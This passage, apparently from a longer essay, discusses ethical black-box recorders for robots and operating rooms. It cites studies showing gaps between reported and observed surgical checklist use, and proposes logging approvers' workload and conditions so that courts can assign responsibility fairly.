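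Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern recorders log more than 1,000 measurements. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots. They argued that it would be critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so to establishing who was responsible.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact directly with people. The recorder stores the robot's sensor readings, its decisions, the movements its software ordered and the movements the robot actually made, all with the date and time. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

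The draft would need changes before it could settle disputes about approvals. It has a field for one person responsible for the robot but none for someone's approval of an act, although manufacturers may add their own fields. Recording the reason for a robot's decision is optional. Each record ends with a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, which can reveal accidental damage. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic method, so someone who deliberately altered a record could calculate a new checksum to match.

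Once a recorder's memory is full, new records replace the oldest. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. That is enough for a crash, which people notice at once. A patient may not notice a badly aligned knee for months, so to keep the record a hospital would have to copy the robot's data after every operation.

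Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested a recorder in a staged accident. A volunteer played "Paul", a warehouse worker wearing a powered frame that helped him lift boxes. Paul scuffled with his supervisor, who fell and hurt his back. Paul then ignored his manager's advice to take a break and kept working alone until a box fell on his face. The researchers had scripted a power cut as the cause. Two investigators who did not know the script interviewed the participants and examined the recorder's data, which had 12 readings a second.

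They identified the power cut with high confidence, because every reading had dropped to zero when Paul fell. They could not establish whether Paul had pushed his supervisor. The data showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that he had not, but a fault had prevented the recorder from capturing his muscle signals.

The paper calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power cut, but the debriefing showed that they could also mean the recorder had failed. The paper recommends adding a regular signal to show that the robot is switched on and working. A loan file with no evidence marked as opened is ambiguous in the same way, because the officer may have ignored the evidence or the logging may have failed.

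The investigators wished they had studied the data before the interviews so they could ask better questions. They also saw a danger in starting with the data, since it can be persuasive yet show only part of what happened. The 12 readings did not show that Paul's manager had urged him to stop.

### Recorders in the operating theatre

Some hospitals use a recorder called the OR Black Box, which combines video and sound from the operating theatre with the patient's vital signs and equipment data. Its recordings have shown how far a written record can differ from what people did.

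*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared patients' records with videos of 45 gynaecological operations at a hospital in Copenhagen. The staff go through 28 checks, such as confirming the patient's identity and allergies, and a nurse ticks them off on a screen. On average, the staff completed 89% of the checks according to the records and 47% according to the videos.

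The researchers counted a check only if someone mentioned it aloud at the right time, so some of the difference may reflect checks that people made silently. Silent checks cannot explain the gap for the final stage of the checklist, which the records reported for 93% of operations and the videos showed in 80%. Across the 45 operations, about six records described a stage that the team never carried out. The staff had also consented to being filmed, which might have made them more careful than usual.

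A larger study, *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026), found almost the same gap in the checks before the first incision in 212 operations on blood vessels. According to a summary by the recorder's maker, teams reported completing 95.5% of the checks, while observers saw 46.8%. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the checks and less thorough when they did.

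A surgeon confirming a machine's cutting plan leaves the same kind of record as a nurse ticking a box on these checklists, even though the checklists don't record approvals of a machine's proposal. In both studies, the records were wrong in ways that favoured the people who made them. A court should therefore be cautious about treating a ticked box as proof that the check was done.

It is less certain that better checks lead to better outcomes. *An operating room black box analysis* (Al Abbas, Meier and colleagues, 2024) linked better use of the checklist to lower mortality and shorter hospital stays among 4,581 patients. Teams may have skipped more checks in emergencies, when patients were already at greater risk, so the association does not show that the checks saved lives. Teodor Grantcharov, who developed the recorder, co-wrote this study and the Danish one.

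There is some evidence that the recordings help teams improve. *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room* (Slosse, Allemang--Trivalle and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Jung and colleagues that reported significantly fewer technical errors and communication failures after a year of use.

### Objections to detailed logs

Time spent is useful mainly as evidence against a review, because an officer who knows that the system records time can leave a file open without reading it. Nobody can read a 20-page file in eight seconds, but a record of eight minutes shows only that the officer had time to read it. Faking long reviews is also difficult on a large scale. If Roy's log showed a full check of all 200 files, the total would far exceed her working day, and an auditor would see that the times overlapped. A lender that rewarded officers for long reviews would encourage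 faking, so it should test officers with planted errors instead.

A more serious worry is that detailed logs expose the approver but not the manager. The system records Roy's every click, while the order to sign 200 files may exist only in an email or may never have been written down. A court that saw Roy had approved a file in four seconds would naturally blame him. Better logging could therefore strengthen the moral crumple zone.

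The remedy is to record the working conditions in the same place. An entry for one of Roy's unread files might read: "File 143 of 200 assigned today. Not opened. Branch manager refused request for a limit of 120, 4 March." A court could infer from this that Roy did not review the file, that the workload made a full review impossible, and that the manager knew. The entry should also include any target for speed or for agreement with the model, because a target such as naviHealth's is relevant to whether the approver was free to refuse.

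Even if managers respond by setting quotas orally, the software that distributes the files can still count them, and it can log a request for more time even when nobody answers it. The greater difficulty is that the deployer designs the log and has little reason to collect evidence against itself. Regulators would probably have to require these fields, as the existing rules require signatures.

Monitoring also burdens the people who do the work. Slosse and colleagues surveyed 699 French operating-theatre professionals. About 80% expected recording to increase stress, and more than 80% feared managers would use it for surveillance and control. Few had worked with a recorder, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is better evidence of staff's fears than of recording's actual effects. Those fears still matter because a deployer needs the staff's cooperation.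 Among surgical staff, 53% thought measures taken in advance could avoid the risks, compared with 38% of anaesthesia staff.

One such measure would be to withhold individual times from line managers and release them only when someone disputes a decision. Another is to ask for fewer written reasons. If each reason takes 30 seconds to write, an officer who checks 120 files a day would spend an hour writing instead of reading. Writing reasons for a random tenth of the files would take six minutes. The system can collect the rest of the entry automatically.

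Finally, people who expect a lawsuit may write less, or write only what protects them. More than three quarters of the French professionals feared that recordings could be used against them. But 70% of the patients who had suffered complications counted the use of recordings as legal evidence among the benefits, compared with 47% of the other patients.

Hospitals that introduce recorders are often advised to remove names and delete recordings early. This protects candid discussion, but it would destroy the evidence an injured patient needs. It seems better to keep two records with different rules. The approval log, including the plan, what the screen showed, the times and the workload, should be available to a court for as long as the patient can sue. The team's later discussion of how to do better could be confidential, as American law already allows for some reports that hospitals make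 to improve safety. A surgeon could then admit to colleagues that she should have checked the registration twice, and the patient could still find out from the log whether the surgeon had checked it.
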